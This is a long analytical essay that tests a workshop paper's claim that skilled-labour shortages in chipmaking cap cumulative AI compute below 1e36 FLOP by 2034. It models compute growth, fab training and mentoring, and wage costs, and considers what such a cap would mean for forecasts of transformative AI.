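# Do shortages of skilled workers cap AI training compute by the mid-2030s, and what would that mean for transformative AI timelines?

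## The claim and the terms it uses

AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic used in AI models. Companies install tens of thousands of them at a time in data centres to train new models and run existing ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months since 2010. Growth at that pace requires many new chips. Their supply depends on factories, machines and money, and also on engineers and technicians whose skills take years to learn.

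*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, July 2025) argues that bottlenecks in human capital make a cumulative compute capacity of more than 1e36 FLOP unlikely by 2034. Human capital here means the skills and experience of a workforce rather than its size. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication, and 1e36 is a 1 followed by 36 zeros. The paper concludes that this limit lowers the odds of some near-term scenarios for transformative AI, but it still describes a significant expansion of chip production as plausible.

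The work was a poster at a workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). According to ICML, both technical and policy specialists review each workshop submission, though workshop review is usually lighter than main conference review. Lennart Heim was also a lead author of the 2024 paper on computing power. Maximilian Negele is a doctoral student in engineering at Oxford who previously led European AI policy at a RAND centre, according to a profile by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

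Only the poster's abstract is readily available, and its three sentences give the result without the derivation. They include no workforce model, no growth rates and no probability for "unlikely". Anyone who wants to test the figure has to rebuild the estimate from other evidence.

Negele and colleagues wrote in their abstract that "manufacturing capacity alone" is unlikely to take the world past 1e36 FLOP, and "alone" can be read in two ways. They may have meant that they considered chip production in isolation, setting aside electricity, finance and demand. The real total could then fall short for reasons unrelated to chip workers. Or they may have meant growth in the number of chips, as distinct from growth in the speed of each chip. In that case, faster designs might carry the total past a level that extra factories could not reach. The first reading is somewhat more natural because the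 abstract never mentions chip speed, but that omission isn't conclusive.

If they meant isolation, the limit has become more relevant since they wrote. Power for data centres was the most common constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the tightest constraint is shifting to chip production, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

### Stock, total and training run

The claim is about cumulative compute, which is easy to confuse with the compute stock and training compute. The compute stock is the combined speed of all AI chips in service at one time, in operations per second (FLOP/s). Cumulative compute is the number of operations the stock could perform up to a given date. Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train one model.

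Suppose a small country owns 1,000 chips, each about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which manages around 1e15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Its compute stock is 1e18 FLOP/s. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chips could perform 3.15e25 FLOP in the first year. At the start of the second year, the country buys another 1,000 chips, which doubles the stock to 2e18 FLOP/s. The second year adds 6.3e25 FLOP, bringing cumulative compute to about 9.5e25 FLOP. That year, a laboratory uses 500 of the chips for 90 days to train a model and runs them at 40% of their top speed. Its training compute is about 1.6e24 FLOP, less than 2% of the cumulative figure.

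A world with 1e36 FLOP of cumulative compute would not contain a model trained on anything close to 1e36 FLOP, for at least two reasons. First, most AI computing goes into running models rather than training them. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that running models accounted for 90% of its machine learning workload, and a Google figure of 60% of machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. Both numbers predate ChatGPT. Second, the chips are divided among companies. One estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts a single AI company's share of the world's data-centre AI chips at 10% to 40% at any one time.

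The sum also depends heavily on its last few years. If the compute stock doubles every year, the latest year accounts for about half of all the operations so far, and a one-year delay in growth roughly halves the total at any fixed date. Slow training of workers could therefore greatly reduce the total without ever stopping production, just by holding growth back for a few years. The abstract gives no starting date for its count, but this hardly matters because the early years add so little.

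*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the yearly supply of new AI chips at roughly 1e22 FLOP/s of peak speed. At that speed, one year's supply of chips would take about three million years to perform 1e36 FLOP.

### How an AI chip is made, and by whom

Nvidia designs most AI chips. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) gives the order of design work as architecture, verification and then physical implementation. Architects choose the chip's calculating units and decide how data will move between them. Verification engineers then search for errors in simulation, because nobody can rewire a chip once it is made. Physical design engineers turn the result into a map of billions of transistors and the wires that join them. All of them rely on specialised software, called electronic design automation, from a few companies that need programmers who also understand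 circuits.

The hardest machine to obtain for the factory that will print this design is the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which projects the pattern onto silicon with light of very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes it. Sastry and colleagues note that the technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML and its suppliers employ optical physicists, precision-mechanics specialists, software engineers, and field engineers who install and maintain the machines at customers' sites. The consultancy McKinsey reports that makers of chip equipment also struggle to add the capabilities they need. Their parts suppliers are often midsize firms, so a skills shortage two or three steps up the supply chain can still slow the chip factory.

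Wafer fabrication comes next, in a factory called a fab. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and technologies of 7 nanometres and below (smaller numbers mark newer generations) brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The work is repetitive and extremely precise. Arena Magazine describes machines that implant boron or phosphorus to create regions where current can or cannot flow, lay down wires and insulation only a few atoms thick, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A leading-edge chip takes thousands of such steps and may have a hundred layers.

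Small faults add up over thousands of steps and lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, which determines how many usable chips a fab produces. Process engineers manage the settings for particular steps, yield engineers trace defects to their causes, and technicians maintain the machines around the clock. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, stress that a fab cannot operate at scale without a steady supply of people who have specialised skills and can work in a cleanroom. Much of what the best of these workers know is tacit, meaning they learned it on the job and could not easily write it down. For that reason, an earlier policy brief from the same Georgetown research centre, CSET, recommended making it easier for employees of companies like TSMC to move to the United States.

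The pool of people with such experience may be small. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superhuman AI, estimates that probably only two or three plants run the five-nanometre process used for many AI chips. Building a new fab takes three to five years and requires skilled construction workers as well as chip engineers.

AI processors need fast memory to be of much use. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which is stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. These companies have their own fabs and process engineers, whose experience with memory only partly carries over to processors. In the most common packaging method, which TSMC calls CoWoS, machines join the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base that carries data between them. Packaging engineers deal with heat, warping and tiny faulty connections,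 and test engineers screen out the parts that fail. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron then assemble the finished parts into servers, with a workforce that is larger and quicker to train.

Output can grow only if every one of these steps grows, so the step in shortest supply, which economists call the binding constraint, sets the pace. Processor production was not the binding constraint in 2025. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value that year, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A shortage of workers in one specialism can hold back the whole chain even when people with other skills are easy to find. A yield engineer at a processor fab, for example, cannot fill a vacancy in memory stacking at short notice.

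The 12% figure also gives some support to the more optimistic half of Negele and colleagues' conclusion. If AI takes an eighth of advanced processor output, manufacturers can make many more AI chips by converting lines that now serve phones and laptops, where the engineers are already trained. But that reserve is shrinking. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) put Nvidia's share of leading-edge wafers at perhaps 0.5%, which left room for a hundredfold increase by reallocation. By 2025 the room was closer to eightfold, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates count different companies and define "advanced" differently. Beyond that point, growth has to come from faster chips or from new fabs with new staff. Williams reported in *TSMC AI capacity* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested his company's demand alone could push TSMC to more than double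 its capacity within a decade. That would be a big expansion for the chip industry, but slow compared with a training budget that doubles every six months.

### Why forecasters tie transformative AI to compute

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system need not think like a person or pass any particular test, and many specialised systems together could meet it.

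A definition of that kind gives forecasters nothing to measure in advance, so they use compute instead. Researchers have found that a model's error on its training task, such as predicting the next word of a text, falls along a power law as developers add compute, data and model size. Compute is also easy to count, since chips are physical objects with known speeds. Ajeya Cotra in 2020 and Tom Davidson in 2023 built forecasts from two estimates. The first is the training requirement, which is the number of operations it would take to train a system that does most intellectual work more cheaply than people do. The second is the number of operations a developer could afford in each future year. Transformative AI becomes likely around the date when the second number overtakes the first, and anything that slows the supply of chips delays that date.

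The method has known weaknesses. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute as a guide for policy, caution that a smooth fall in training error does not reliably predict when a model will manage a particular task. The training requirement also falls as algorithms improve, because better algorithms get more out of each operation.

The result of the 2023 forecast depends heavily on that target. The forecast took Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which had been growing by about 50% a year, and extended the trend to $36 trillion a year in 2042. That revenue would take about 50 million wafers a year, or 25 times the world's leading-edge output when the forecast was made. This scenario, which the forecast treated as aggressive, still fell about twentyfold short of the highest estimate of the compute required, though the same factories would have been enough for a requirement twenty times lower.

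The argument about chip workers raises two questions. Is there a ceiling on compute, and if so, would it affect when transformative AI arrives? Evidence on one does little to answer the other.

A cap on training compute could slow growth without stopping it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats fast growth in the compute stock as possible but increasingly expensive. Once expansion outruns the normal pace of building fabs and machines, the extra cost rises with roughly the fourth power of speed, so doubling the speed multiplies that cost by sixteen. For ordinary capital, the extra cost rises with the square, so doubling the speed multiplies it by four. Enough spending can therefore loosen such a limit somewhat. A shortage of experienced engineers could work the same way if higher pay draws people from other jobs, or it could be harder to relieve if experience takes time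 to build. The date matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that chip production is unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 if investment holds up, which is compatible with a limit that arrives by 2034.

The ceiling's effect on timelines depends on how it compares with the training requirement once better algorithms have lowered that requirement. Even a severe shortage of chip workers could cause no delay if the requirement is far below the ceiling, but a modest shortage could delay transformative AI by years if the requirement is just above it. Negele and colleagues claimed an effect on "some near-term scenarios", but they do not name the scenarios in their abstract.

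## How much computing the world could accumulate by 2034

A limit of 1e36 FLOP constrains the world only if chip production would otherwise allow that much compute. We can check this from chip sales, using the same steps as for the small country with 1,000 chips. The number of AI chips that companies add in a year, multiplied by the speed of each chip, gives the new FLOP/s. Summing these additions over the chips' service life (the years a chip runs before its owner retires it) gives the total stock. We then multiply the stock by 3.15e7 seconds a year and by utilisation, the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice, and sum over the years to the end of 2034. The cumulative compute figure assumes 100% utilisation, although real workloads achieve much less.

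### The chips sold so far

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The total tripled during that year, so companies added about 13 million. Of the 20 million, about 16 million were running by the end of December if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

These counts assume 8-bit arithmetic. A chip can store each number in 16 binary digits, or in 8 for less precision and more speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates one H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that halving the number of digits usually doubles the speed, which is consistent with the H100's 1e15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The choice of format therefore changes the number of FLOP while barely changing the number of H100-equivalents.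 In 16-bit arithmetic, companies added about 1.3e22 FLOP/s in 2025 and had sold 2e22 FLOP/s in total. Most of Epoch AI's ranges span a factor of about two, which is too little to affect the comparison with 1e36.

Whether compute grew through more chips or faster ones matters for the argument about workers. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates show that the main designers sold about 7.7 million AI chips in the first three quarters of 2025, averaging 1.26 times the speed of an H100. In the same months of 2024, they sold about 6 million, averaging 0.57 times that speed. Total speed therefore rose 2.8-fold, while the number of chips rose by less than a third. This comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of chip design, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors join two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the fabs had to make both. Even so, compute grew very fast that year without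 chip output coming close to tripling.

Sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly since the rush that followed ChatGPT. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, shows up in its sales. Shipments of Google's chips, known as TPUs, show no such lull. Venkat Somala and Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that shipments by Broadcom, Google's manufacturing partner, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. The third-quarter shipments were about two and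 a half times Google's total for the same quarter of 2025, which puts TPUs roughly on the general trend.

### Carrying the trend to 2034

If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, companies will add 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026. This would raise the stock from 20 million to 53 million, with an average of about 37 million over the year. At 1e15 FLOP/s each, 37 million H100-equivalents could perform 1.2e30 FLOP in a year (3.15e7 seconds). Repeating this calculation for each year gives the following path, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and no installation delay.

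| Year | Added in the year (H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end (H100-equivalents) | Operations possible in the year | Total since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 million | 20 million | 4e29 | 4e29 |
| 2026 | 33 million | 53 million | 1.2e30 | 1.6e30 |
| 2028 | 210 million | 350 million | 7.6e30 | 1.2e31 |
| 2031 | 3.3 billion | 5.4 billion | 1.2e32 | 2e32 |
| 2034 | 51 billion | 85 billion | 1.9e33 | 3.1e33 |

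The total comes to about 3e33 FLOP, roughly 1/320 of 1e36. On this path the world would pass 1e36 in about 2041. The total falls to 1.3e33 FLOP under more cautious inputs, in which companies added only 1e22 FLOP/s in 2025 and additions double every 10 months. That doubling time is close to the growth Epoch AI measured for Nvidia's chips alone since 2019.

Because growth compounds over nine years, the yearly rate affects the 2034 total far more than the starting point does. The next table varies the rate and holds the 2025 figures fixed.

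| Yearly growth in additions | Where the rate comes from | Total by end of 2034 | Times short of 1e36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Spending stays flat and chips get 30% better value each year | 6e31 | 18,000 |
| 2.3-fold | Nvidia chips since 2019 | 1.7e33 | 600 |
| 2.5-fold | All main designers since 2024 | 3.1e33 | 320 |
| 3.3-fold | All main designers, 2022 to 2025 | 2.6e34 | 38 |
| 4.1-fold | Top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2022 to 2025 | 1.5e35 | 7 |
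| 5.2-fold | The rate that reaches 1e36 | 1e36 | 1 |

Even the top of the interval for the older, faster trend, which includes the 2023 surge, falls short of 1e36 by a factor of seven. Reaching 1e36 would take slightly more than fivefold growth every year for nine years. One of those years is almost over, and its growth looks like 2.5-fold, so the other eight would have to average about 5.7-fold. The industry would need to match its 2023 growth for eight years in a row, starting from a base that is already dozens of times larger.

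Performing 1e36 FLOP in a single year would take about 32 trillion H100s running at full speed, or about 4,000 for every person alive.

Cost is another reason to think that 1e36 is very far off, and it also counts against the 2.5-fold trend. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and notes that chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continues, spending must grow about 1.9-fold a year for additions of computing to grow 2.5-fold a year. Spending would then reach around $190 trillion a year by 2034, well above present world output. Reaching 1e36 would cost more than a thousand times present world output. The 3e33 figure is therefore already on the high side, unless AI speeds up economic growth enormously.

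Negele and colleagues' total of 1e36 FLOP by 2034 is an upper bound far above the trend. Reaching it would be unlikely whether chip makers could hire every engineer they wanted or a severe shortage cut growth in half, so it can't be read as a forecast that growth will slow.

The 1e36 bound is still useful to forecasters who think AI will set off an industrial explosion before 2034, with chip output multiplying several times a year, because they need to know whether there would be enough people to run the fabs. It may be an estimate of how fast chip makers could expand if money and demand were no obstacle, which would explain why it is well above the trend. Other forecasters need to know whether a labour shortage would slow growth at much lower totals, where it could matter a great deal, and the bound doesn't show that. If a lack of trained workers held growth in additions to twofold a year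 instead of 2.5-fold, the total by 2034 would drop from 3e33 to about 6e32, a loss of four-fifths.

### Can a different way of counting close the gap?

A gap of 320 times suggests that Negele and colleagues may have been counting something else, most obviously operations at lower precision. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes AI training moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit. Counting 8-bit operations doubles the total to about 6e33, which is still 160 times short. Newer chips also work in 4-bit formats, and if speed doubles again the shortfall is 80 times. Even if chips could run at sixteen times their 16-bit speed with one-bit numbers, the narrowest possible, the total would be 20 times too small, and it is doubtful that anyone could train a good model that way.

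Longer service life would add even less. When additions grow 2.5-fold a year, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of everything ever sold. In the path above, no chip is ever retired, so longer service life cannot raise the total. It would matter much more if growth stalled, because old chips would then be a large part of the stock.

Negele and colleagues could have used "capacity" more broadly in their abstract, to mean all the operations that the chips made by 2034 will perform before they wear out, including those after 2034. Eighty-five billion H100-equivalents with five years of life each could perform 1.3e34 FLOP, which is 75 times too few. Using 4-bit arithmetic as well would bring the total to 5e34, which is 19 times too few.

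Other adjustments lower the total. A three-month delay between sale and operation cuts it by about a fifth. If chips average 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.2e33 operations by 2034, roughly 800 times fewer than 1e36.

Measures of useful output come closer because they grow faster than raw speed. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much agentic work, meaning long tasks with many steps, the world's chips could do. That capacity grew 4.6-fold, while 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. Li's index also accounts for a chip's memory and its links to other chips, which often limit a running model more than arithmetic does. If additions by this measure rose 4.6-fold every year from 2025, the total would reach about 4e35 by 2034 and still fall short. But one year's growth is weak evidence for a nine-year projection, and the index doesn't count FLOP.

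Negele and colleagues seem much more likely to have meant physical operations than effective compute, which multiplies physical compute by the gain from better algorithms. They wrote about manufacturing capacity, which doesn't affect how efficient training methods are. Effective compute is, however, the only definition that closes the gap without implausible assumptions, since algorithms would only have to get 1.9 times more efficient each year after 2025. The claim would then predict a slowdown, because the trend would otherwise reach 1e36 by 2034.

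### From the world's total to one training run

The companies that train the leading models use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them were using at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. Together they had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. The estimates have wide ranges, especially for Google and Meta, which share chips between their AI labs and the rest of the business. The remaining chips are used to recommend posts and advertisements, run open models, serve cloud customers and train smaller systems.

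OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and development. If the other labs split theirs similarly, about a fifth of the world's operating chips were used for research and training for leading models. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not the final training runs that produced its models. If that pattern still holds, final runs at the five labs use less than a tenth of the world's AI compute.

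A single training run uses far less than that. Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model is about 9.4e26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform that many operations in about six days at full 16-bit speed, or in 16 days at 40% utilisation. The estimate is less than a thousandth of what all the world's AI chips could do in 2026. The true record may be higher, since about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The comparison is also slightly imprecise because Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

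If the largest training run keeps the same share of the world's yearly computing capacity, it would use about 1.5e30 FLOP in 2034 on the 2.5-fold path, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-6 Astra's. The largest run could be bigger if the industry were more concentrated. For example, a developer with 40% of the world's chips, the top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, might use half of them for one 100-day run at 40% utilisation, which would take about 4e31 FLOP.

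Extending the recent growth in training runs gives an even higher figure. Training compute has doubled every six months since 2010, which is about fourfold growth a year. Our World in Data now puts the rate at 4.3-fold, and Epoch AI measures about fivefold for leading language models since 2020. Extending the 4.3-fold rate from GPT-6 Astra gives a run of 1.1e32 FLOP in late 2034. At 40% utilisation, that run would use 15% of all the computing the world's AI chips did that year. Training runs have been able to grow faster than the stock of AI computing power because developers started with a tiny share of it, and this can continue for a while.

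In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the world's stock triples. At that rate, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute couldn't grow faster than the chip supply. A ceiling on chip production would therefore affect the largest training runs after a delay, and would limit them more once the leading labs held most of the chips.

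A training run that stays at one site is limited first by the size of the data centre. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the biggest sites are growing faster than the world's total stock of computing. Pilz and colleagues used a slower trend to project that the leading system would reach 2e22 FLOP/s in 2030. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, that system could train a model with 7e28 FLOP. It would hold about 1% of the world's chips on the 2.5-fold path, so a developer that linked several sites could train a much larger model.

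If the world did reach 1e36 FLOP by the end of 2034, the largest run would use between about 7e32 and 2e34 FLOP, assuming it took the same shares of yearly capacity as in the estimates of 1.5e30 and 4e31.

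## How the supply of trained workers limits growth in chip output

A chip company with enough money can order machines and start building a fab at once. It can also hire experienced engineers from a competitor, but that doesn't increase the industry's total. The industry has to train new people to do that, mostly on the job under experienced staff, so the number of experienced staff today limits how many there can be in a few years.

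### Why fab experience takes time to build

If making a chip took 1,000 steps and each step succeeded 99.9% of the time, only 37% of chips would work. For 90% to work, engineers would have to raise the success rate of the average step to 99.99%.

Engineers can't tune a fab's manufacturing process one step at a time, because the steps affect each other. An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States explains in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* that a change at step 50 might cause defects at step 350. Patterns that print well on test wafers can also fail once the fab is running 1,000 wafers a day. Engineers therefore have to run real wafers, find out which chips fail, adjust the settings and run more. A wafer can take months to pass through the fab, and reaching a good yield at the leading edge has historically taken one to two years. Engineers can run many trials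 in parallel, but they still have to wait for each batch.

A producer's costs tend to fall as it gains experience, a pattern economists call the learning curve. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* concludes that chip makers learn mainly through deliberate work on yields, rather than as a by-product of production. Because that work takes engineers' time, a company can't rely on more machines and wafers alone to speed up its learning. The paper also argues that some of the knowledge is specific to the plant where engineers developed the process, so the company in effect loses it when it moves the process elsewhere.

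In Semiconductor Engineering's *Transferring Skills Getting Harder*, William Chen of ASE, a chip-packaging company, describes a packaging process that another company handed to ASE after declaring it ready for production. Getting it to work took 14 painful months. Intel built its fabs as exact copies of each other, but according to a reader's account repeated by The Good Men Project, it still had to move about 50 people and their families at a time from Israel to Ireland to teach the next plant, and later sent the Irish team to the United States. This third-hand anecdote is weak evidence, but it is consistent with ASE's experience.

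Companies can write down or centralise some of what their engineers know. Campbell, in *Japanese and U.S. Semiconductor Firms*, describes a fab engineer who estimated that headquarters had already solved, or could easily solve, about half of the problems he reported. For the other half, he and the experts had to decide what new data to collect. Good records and a strong central team could therefore shorten training considerably, though they help less with new problems.

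Experience also goes out of date. When 7-nanometre chips were new, a training supervisor at Micron told Semiconductor Engineering that the expertise needed for a course was spread across dozens of engineers and the content could be obsolete a year later. Foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, often staffed each new generation of technology with an entirely new team. This kept the existing production lines running, but the new team had not learned the lessons of the previous generation.

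### A model of mentoring

The model below is an illustration of how a labour limit could work. Negele and colleagues may have used a quite different method.

Each experienced worker trains m recruits at a time. A recruit takes T years to reach competence, which means doing the job unsupervised and being able to train others. A fraction d of the experienced staff leaves each year. The number of experienced staff then grows at a yearly rate of

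m/T − d

and after t years it has multiplied by e^((m/T − d) × t). With one recruit per mentor, three years to competence and 5% attrition, the rate is 1/3 − 0.05 = 0.283. Over the nine years from 2025 to 2034, experienced staff multiply by e^(0.283 × 9), or about 13.

Compute output can grow faster than the workforce because each worker may produce more wafers, each wafer may provide more computing power, and AI chips may take a larger share of advanced wafers.

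| Factor | Assumption | Growth over nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | m = 1, T = 3 years, d = 5% | 13-fold |
| Wafers per worker | 5% more each year | 1.6-fold |
| Computing speed per wafer | 1.35 times as much each year | 15-fold |
| AI's share of advanced wafers | Rises from 12% to 60% | 5-fold |
| Yearly compute output | All four multiplied | About 1,500-fold |

To reach 1e36 FLOP by 2034, yearly output would have to grow more than two-million-fold, which is over a thousand times the 1,500-fold growth on this path. The path is closer to the recent trend. It is equivalent to growth of 2.25-fold a year, while the trend of 2.5-fold a year comes to about 3,800-fold over nine years. In the model, a shortage of trained workers would therefore cut the world's total by 2034 from 3e33 FLOP to about 1.4e33.

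That smaller gap depends on guesses. If speed per wafer rose 1.5-fold a year instead of 1.35-fold, output would grow 3,800-fold and match the trend with no extra workers. Under these assumptions, 1e36 is far out of reach, but we can't tell from the model whether a lack of workers would slow the industry's current growth.

The formula also overestimates growth because it adds new mentors continuously from the first month, although a recruit who needs three years of training can't teach anyone until that training ends. With that delay, the workforce doubles every three years. It would grow eightfold in nine years without attrition and about fivefold with it. Compute output would then grow about 590-fold, or twofold a year.

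The results depend heavily on m and T. Attrition is 5% in every row of the next table, and the compute column uses the formula.

| Recruits per mentor (m) | Years to competence (T) | Staff growth by the formula | Compute growth | Staff growth if recruits must finish before teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.9-fold | 330-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 5 | 3.9-fold | 450-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 1 | 3 | 13-fold | 1,500-fold | 5-fold |
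| 1 | 2 | 57-fold | 6,600-fold | 14-fold |
| 2 | 2 | 5,200-fold | 600,000-fold | 90-fold |

TSMC would run out of possible recruits long before it reached the staffing in the last row, so mentoring is no longer the limit there. That row multiplies its present staff by more than 5,000, to about 470 million people, which is more than the population of the United States. Even that many workers would not produce enough to reach 1e36 FLOP by 2034, which would require about 23,000 times the present staff.

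Thirteenfold growth is less absurd but would still take TSMC to about 1.2 million employees. *JobPulse* (2025) cites a forecast by the US Semiconductor Industry Association that the United States will create nearly 4 million more jobs requiring technical skills by 2030, and that about a third of roles such as technician, engineer and computer scientist will go unfilled. A chip maker expanding at that speed would compete with many other employers for the same graduates.

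### How realistic the assumptions are

Some jobs take much longer to learn than others. According to the Samsung engineer, quick-start courses prepare people for entry-level technician roles in eight to ten weeks, and a full technician's qualification takes two years. The engineer concludes that the shortage of technicians is not a serious limit, because more spending on training can fix it fairly quickly.

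Training at TSMC's Arizona site seems to have started somewhat more slowly. The company's *2025 Sustainability Report* describes an apprenticeship programme there that began in April 2025 and trained about 130 people that year. By December, 35 apprentices had finished more than 1,500 hours of on-the-job training and passed their first-semester courses, and eight equipment technicians had earned maintenance certificates.

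Engineers probably need longer. Bringing a leading-edge process from its first wafers to a good yield normally takes one to two years, so an engineer needs that long to see it through once. Learning to teach others takes more time. *The Role of Skill Upgrading in Manufacturing Performance* (Appleyard, 1997) compared a Japanese fab with an American one. In the Japanese fab, the resident expert on each machine, known as the "key man", trained with the equipment engineers for three to twelve months before training other operators. Adding the two periods gives 15 months to three years. This sum is crude because it combines different jobs from different decades, and the key men were already very experienced operators when their training began. Three years is a reasonable guess for an engineer but too long for most technicians.

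Training one recruit for every experienced worker would take much more mentoring than TSMC does now. The company hired 9,225 people in 2025, or 11% of its staff at the start of the year. If recruits take three years to become competent, TSMC has roughly one trainee for every two or three experienced employees. By the end of 2025 it had certified 16,126 "buddies", about 18% of its staff, to help newcomers settle in, and it had 3,881 internal trainers as of June. Buddies mainly help with company culture and don't teach a whole job, so 18% probably overstates the share of staff ready to mentor in the model's sense.

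TSMC may have been able to train many more people than it needed. In 2025 it made early job offers to only 413 of the 701 eligible summer interns, so it wasn't desperate for recruits. Its present mentoring rate is evidence of what a growing company does in a normal year, and its maximum rate in an emergency may be several times higher.

Mentoring and production also need the same people's time. Engineers at Appleyard's American fab spent about 80% of their time on urgent problems. They wanted to train operators to take over some of this work but had little time. The fab was reorganising, changing its wafer size and introducing four new processes at the same time. It scored in the bottom half of a sample of 15 fabs, while the more stable Japanese fab was consistently at the top. A company that expands very fast puts all its plants in a position like the American fab's, where they need the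 most training when their experienced staff are busiest.

TSMC would also have a much less experienced workforce if recruits joined at the rate in the worked example. Average service was 8.9 years at the end of 2025, according to TSMC's *Business Activities*, and would eventually fall to about three years. TSMC plans its staff development on the principle that 70% of learning comes from experience, 20% from feedback and guidance, and 10% from formal training. If that is roughly right, newer staff would make more mistakes and solve problems more slowly, so the assumed 5% yearly gain in wafers per worker looks hard to achieve while staff numbers grow 33% a year.

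Employers may restrict mentoring by choice. In *Experience Required*, Kahl (2026), a former chip engineer, argues that many chip companies advertise only for people who have already done the exact job, which closes off one way for engineers from neighbouring fields to gain that experience. Such hiring mostly moves skilled people between companies. Kahl found no direct estimate of how much of the shortage this explains. If Kahl is right, though, companies could raise m fairly cheaply by hiring electrical engineers from other industries and supervising them for a while.

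Attrition is the best-documented number in the model but the least important. TSMC lost 2.9% of its staff in 2025. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Sends Official Letter Saying "Don't Poach Our People"* gives rates of 6.8% in 2021, 6.7% in 2022 and 3.7% in 2023. With attrition of 3% instead of 5%, staff would grow 15-fold over nine years, and with 7% they would grow 11-fold. Turnover is higher among new hires. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Employee Turnover Rate Soared to 17.6% in 2021* reports that when new-hire turnover reached 17.6%, TSMC wrote to key partners, including ASML, asking them not to hire its people. An engineer who moves from TSMC to ASML still works on chips, so a company's turnover overstates the loss to the industry.

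Obsolescence slows growth in the supply of trained workers. If changing technology made a tenth of the workforce's experience useless each year, the effect would be the same as raising attrition from 5% to 15%, and staff would grow about fivefold instead of 13-fold. The 10% rate is only an example, and no company publishes an actual figure.

### How a small wage bill can still set the limit

Labour costs look too small to limit a chip maker. TSMC's pay and benefits average $136,000 a year across more than 90,000 employees, or about $12 billion in total (TaiwanPlus, *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*). That is about 10% of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion (TSMC, *2026 AGM Minutes*). TSMC could double everyone's pay and still have an operating margin of about 40%. It spent only about 0.04% of its revenue on training.

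Labour's share of costs is 10% at today's mix of people and machines. That share doesn't show what would happen if a company bought ten times as many machines without hiring anyone to run them. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a producer can use more of one input in place of another. The next table shows what happens when a company with a 10% labour share adds machines but keeps its staff fixed.

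| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the machines | Output with 100 times the machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (machines replace people fairly easily) | 7.9-fold | 63-fold |
| 0.5 (machines replace people with difficulty) | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold |
| 0 (each machine needs a fixed crew) | No change | No change |

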